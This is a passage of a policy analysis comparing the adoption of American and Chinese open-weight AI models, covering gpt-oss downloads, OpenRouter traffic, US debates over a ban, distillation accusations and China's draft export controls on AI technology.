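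The evidence from companies is weaker. Mozilla's finding that 79% of developers use open models covers models from every country. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* suggests that most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products, but this is an investor's impression rather than a survey result. The House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

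In October 2025, two months after OpenAI published gpt-oss, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

### What happened to gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models did well for newcomers. To compare models of different ages and sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those that the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. gpt-oss-120b scored 19.19 a week after its release and 20.31 after 180 days. Many models' scores fall after a strong launch. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model in the same class, fell from 4.16 to 0.78 in its first three months.

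By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's open models had 79 million downloads, compared with 118 million for DeepSeek's since July 2025. The monthly total for OpenAI's open models had also passed that of Mistral's whole catalogue. On 23 May, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, each the highest in its size class. The five Chinese models in the top ten of gpt-oss-120b's class had 19.5 million combined.

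OpenAI's models made up only about 4% of all downloads in the study, although they led downloads in the sizes OpenAI published. The Chinese lead comes mostly from sizes in which OpenAI published nothing. Qwen has 44% of downloads among models below 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has 47% among those above 250 billion.

Its position in routed traffic was much weaker. In January 2026, five months after the gpt-oss launch, Chinese developers had almost three-quarters of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. DeepSeek alone had 31.1%, and Xiaomi, which had released its main model only in December, had 27.2%. These percentages cover only the ten most-used open models each month. By August, only one non-Chinese open-weight model was in OpenRouter's overall top ten.

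Some hosts still offered gpt-oss in November. But if Doubleword's customers followed its advice to move to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenAI lost users to a Chinese competitor.

### What would have happened without gpt-oss

The figures most damaging to OpenAI's argument show that the Chinese lead in total downloads grew after the gpt-oss release. Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss days later, when a good American alternative should have mattered most, but the Chinese lead grew from 23 million downloads at the end of July to 428 million by March 2026.

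That comparison can't show what gpt-oss changed, though, because that depends on what the people behind those 79 million downloads would have done without it. A rough calculation limits the possibilities.

| Without gpt-oss, its users would have downloaded | Chinese lead in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| other American models | 428 million, as it was |
| nothing | 507 million |
| Chinese models | 586 million |

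The last row moves each gpt-oss download from the American total to the Chinese one, so each download changes the gap by two. The Chinese lead would then have grown by 563 million since July 2025 instead of 405 million, which means gpt-oss slowed the lead's growth by at most a little over a quarter.

The real effect was probably smaller. Doubleword's separate recommendation for customers who needed an American model shows that some gpt-oss users were choosing only among American models, and would have used Gemma or Llama if OpenAI had published nothing. Others had no such requirement and might well have picked Qwen. Nobody appears to have asked gpt-oss users which group they belong to.

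Downloads may understate what gpt-oss achieved. Its larger model suits organisations that download a file once and run it on their own servers, so their use doesn't show up in OpenRouter's figures. OpenAI said it wanted to reach these customers, and many of them would be reluctant to use a Chinese model. But that also makes them the least likely to have switched to Qwen without gpt-oss. If they would otherwise have stayed with older American models or used no open model, OpenAI served them better but didn't take them from a Chinese developer.

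### Whether one release can hold its users

The history of Llama suggests that a model without good successors can lose users on hosted services while people keep downloading it. Meta's models handled 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025. After the disappointing Llama 4 in April, they dropped out of the monthly top ten, and Lambert and Brand put their share at zero by August. But Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the most-downloaded model in its size class in May 2026, with 152.4 million downloads in total.

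The difference probably comes from how much work it takes to switch. A developer who has fine-tuned Llama and tested a product around it would have to repeat that work with another model, while an OpenRouter customer only has to change the model name in a request. OpenAI's harmony format was supposed to make developers stay, but it can't do much to keep a customer who sends each job to the cheapest suitable model.

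Tunguz found that demand on OpenRouter jumps with each model launch, so the lead changes quickly. DeepSeek's early lead passed to MiniMax and Kimi, and later to models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. Because all of these developers are Chinese, China's position is stronger than any single company's. When one company's model ages, another Chinese company has a newer one ready.

An American developer could win traffic back quickly, since Xiaomi went from nothing to more than a quarter of open-model tokens in about a month. OpenAI would have to publish a competitive open-weight model to do the same, which its own limits on dangerous capabilities may prevent.

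### Other American open models

OpenAI was the most successful American newcomer in the year after August 2025. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads, those of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had 14.8 million and IBM's had 8.6 million. Their combined total was about two-thirds of OpenAI's.

Other companies may matter more in future because they keep publishing. In the same size class as gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B started almost as strongly; it scored 19.38 after two weeks and 10.96 after 60 days. Chip sales also give Nvidia a dependable reason to continue. Google's Gemma has remained the base for about a tenth of new derived models. Ai2 has a smaller following, but it also publishes its training data, which makes its models valuable for research that can't be done with gpt-oss or Qwen.

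Meta has the largest existing base, with 476 million Llama downloads by March 2026. Its new models also fill some of the gaps OpenAI left. Muse Glimmer, at 30 billion parameters, belongs to the class gpt-oss-20b led, and Muse Spark Open competes with the very large models where DeepSeek is strongest. Neither is small enough to challenge Qwen below 10 billion parameters, where most downloads happen. Both are too recent to appear in Lambert and Brand's data, so it's not yet clear whether Meta is taking users from Chinese developers.

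A successful American model can still depend on Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital reports that Western labs use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data (text one model writes to train another). It gives the example of Inkling, whose American developer, Thinking Machines, trained the base model independently but used synthetic data later. A user who switches from Qwen to such a model is counted as an American gain, even though Chinese models helped train it.

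### The American debate over a ban

If American models don't win users on their merits, the government could try to keep Chinese models out. The House committees began their investigation in April 2026, and K3 made the question urgent in July. By September, according to Mozilla's summary, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

In August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for restrictions, citing weak safeguards, use by the Chinese military and smuggled American chips (CNAS, 2026). It also argued that Chinese models are displacing open-source developers in the United States. This is plausible, since a start-up that releases a slightly worse model for free will struggle to attract users. But the growth in downloads of Nvidia's and OpenAI's models shows that a well-made American model can still find users.

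The House committees compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI models would be harder to remove, because it is hard to find all the renamed copies. That is a good reason to act early, but it is also an argument against a ban, which would be hard to enforce. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether the government could carry out a ban at all.

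A ban would also do little to address OpenAI's original argument, which was about other countries. A government in Africa or South-East Asia could keep using Qwen, and might even see a ban as a warning about relying on American technology, especially after the order that switched off Fable 5 in June.

The US government has chosen narrower measures so far. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes limits on what public bodies may buy, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models. As of mid-October, the government had not added Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation and had no broad policy against the practice. The purchasing limits shield American developers from Chinese competition for public customers, but private companies such as Airbnb and start-ups can still choose Chinese models.

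The first group of recommendations in the House committees' findings, published on 20 November, was headed "Build the American Alternative". The committees accept that companies choose Chinese models for sensible reasons. The two chairmen had already named competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation as reasons in a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

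### Distillation and chips

The committees' more serious charge is that Chinese developers used American models to help train competing ones. They say federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, to collect answers from American models on a large scale. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way.

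In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude and introduced new defences, which Zhou describes. One, called "preserved thinking", stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Such edits may make the model reveal more of its reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic also separated its older and newer models more strictly.

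It's hard to say how much of the Chinese lead in open models comes from distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and the committees want tougher policy. Kotasthane and colleagues give efficient model design as another reason for China's low training costs. Distillation also can't explain why American open models are behind, since OpenAI and Meta can train theirs on their own best closed models.

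Access to chips may matter more. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese developers from getting round export controls by using advanced American chips remotely (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rules as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rules and American companies' defences against distillation as a sudden threat to methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

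If both measures work, the next Chinese models will arrive later or be weaker, and American open models will have a better chance. The rules came too late to affect the models people were using in 2026. They also don't help American developers who want to distil other companies' models, a practice Zuckerberg has asked the government to protect.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

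Chinese developers might also give up some of their lead voluntarily. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report by the newsletter ChinaTalk that some labs had begun to keep their newest weights private. ChinaTalk concluded that they couldn't keep paying for expensive models and giving them away. The article, published by an Australian think tank, predicts a mixture of open and closed releases.

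In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to a Reuters report described by CNAS (2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers had predicted a crackdown since R1 came out, but the open releases continued.

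On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026; roughly, "Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), a formal proposal to add 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. It exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. Companies had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, they must register, which is different from asking permission, before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

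Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") reports that the draft restrictions would apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but that future open-source releases could receive a licence automatically. A successor to K3 of the same size would therefore come under the rules, but Moonshot could probably still publish it. Cyber tools would face stricter treatment. EconoTimes reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, which could affect a successor to GLM-5.3.

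CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads it as showing that Beijing could cut off the supply but has not decided to. The automatic licences support the second reading. Publication stays legal, but a company must go through the government first, and the government could later make the licences harder to get.

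If that happened, foreign users would keep the Chinese weights they already had. But those models would age without successors, as gpt-oss has, and their users would start looking for replacements. American developers would gain only if they had good enough models to offer, and in late 2026 Meta and Nvidia look more likely than OpenAI to have them.
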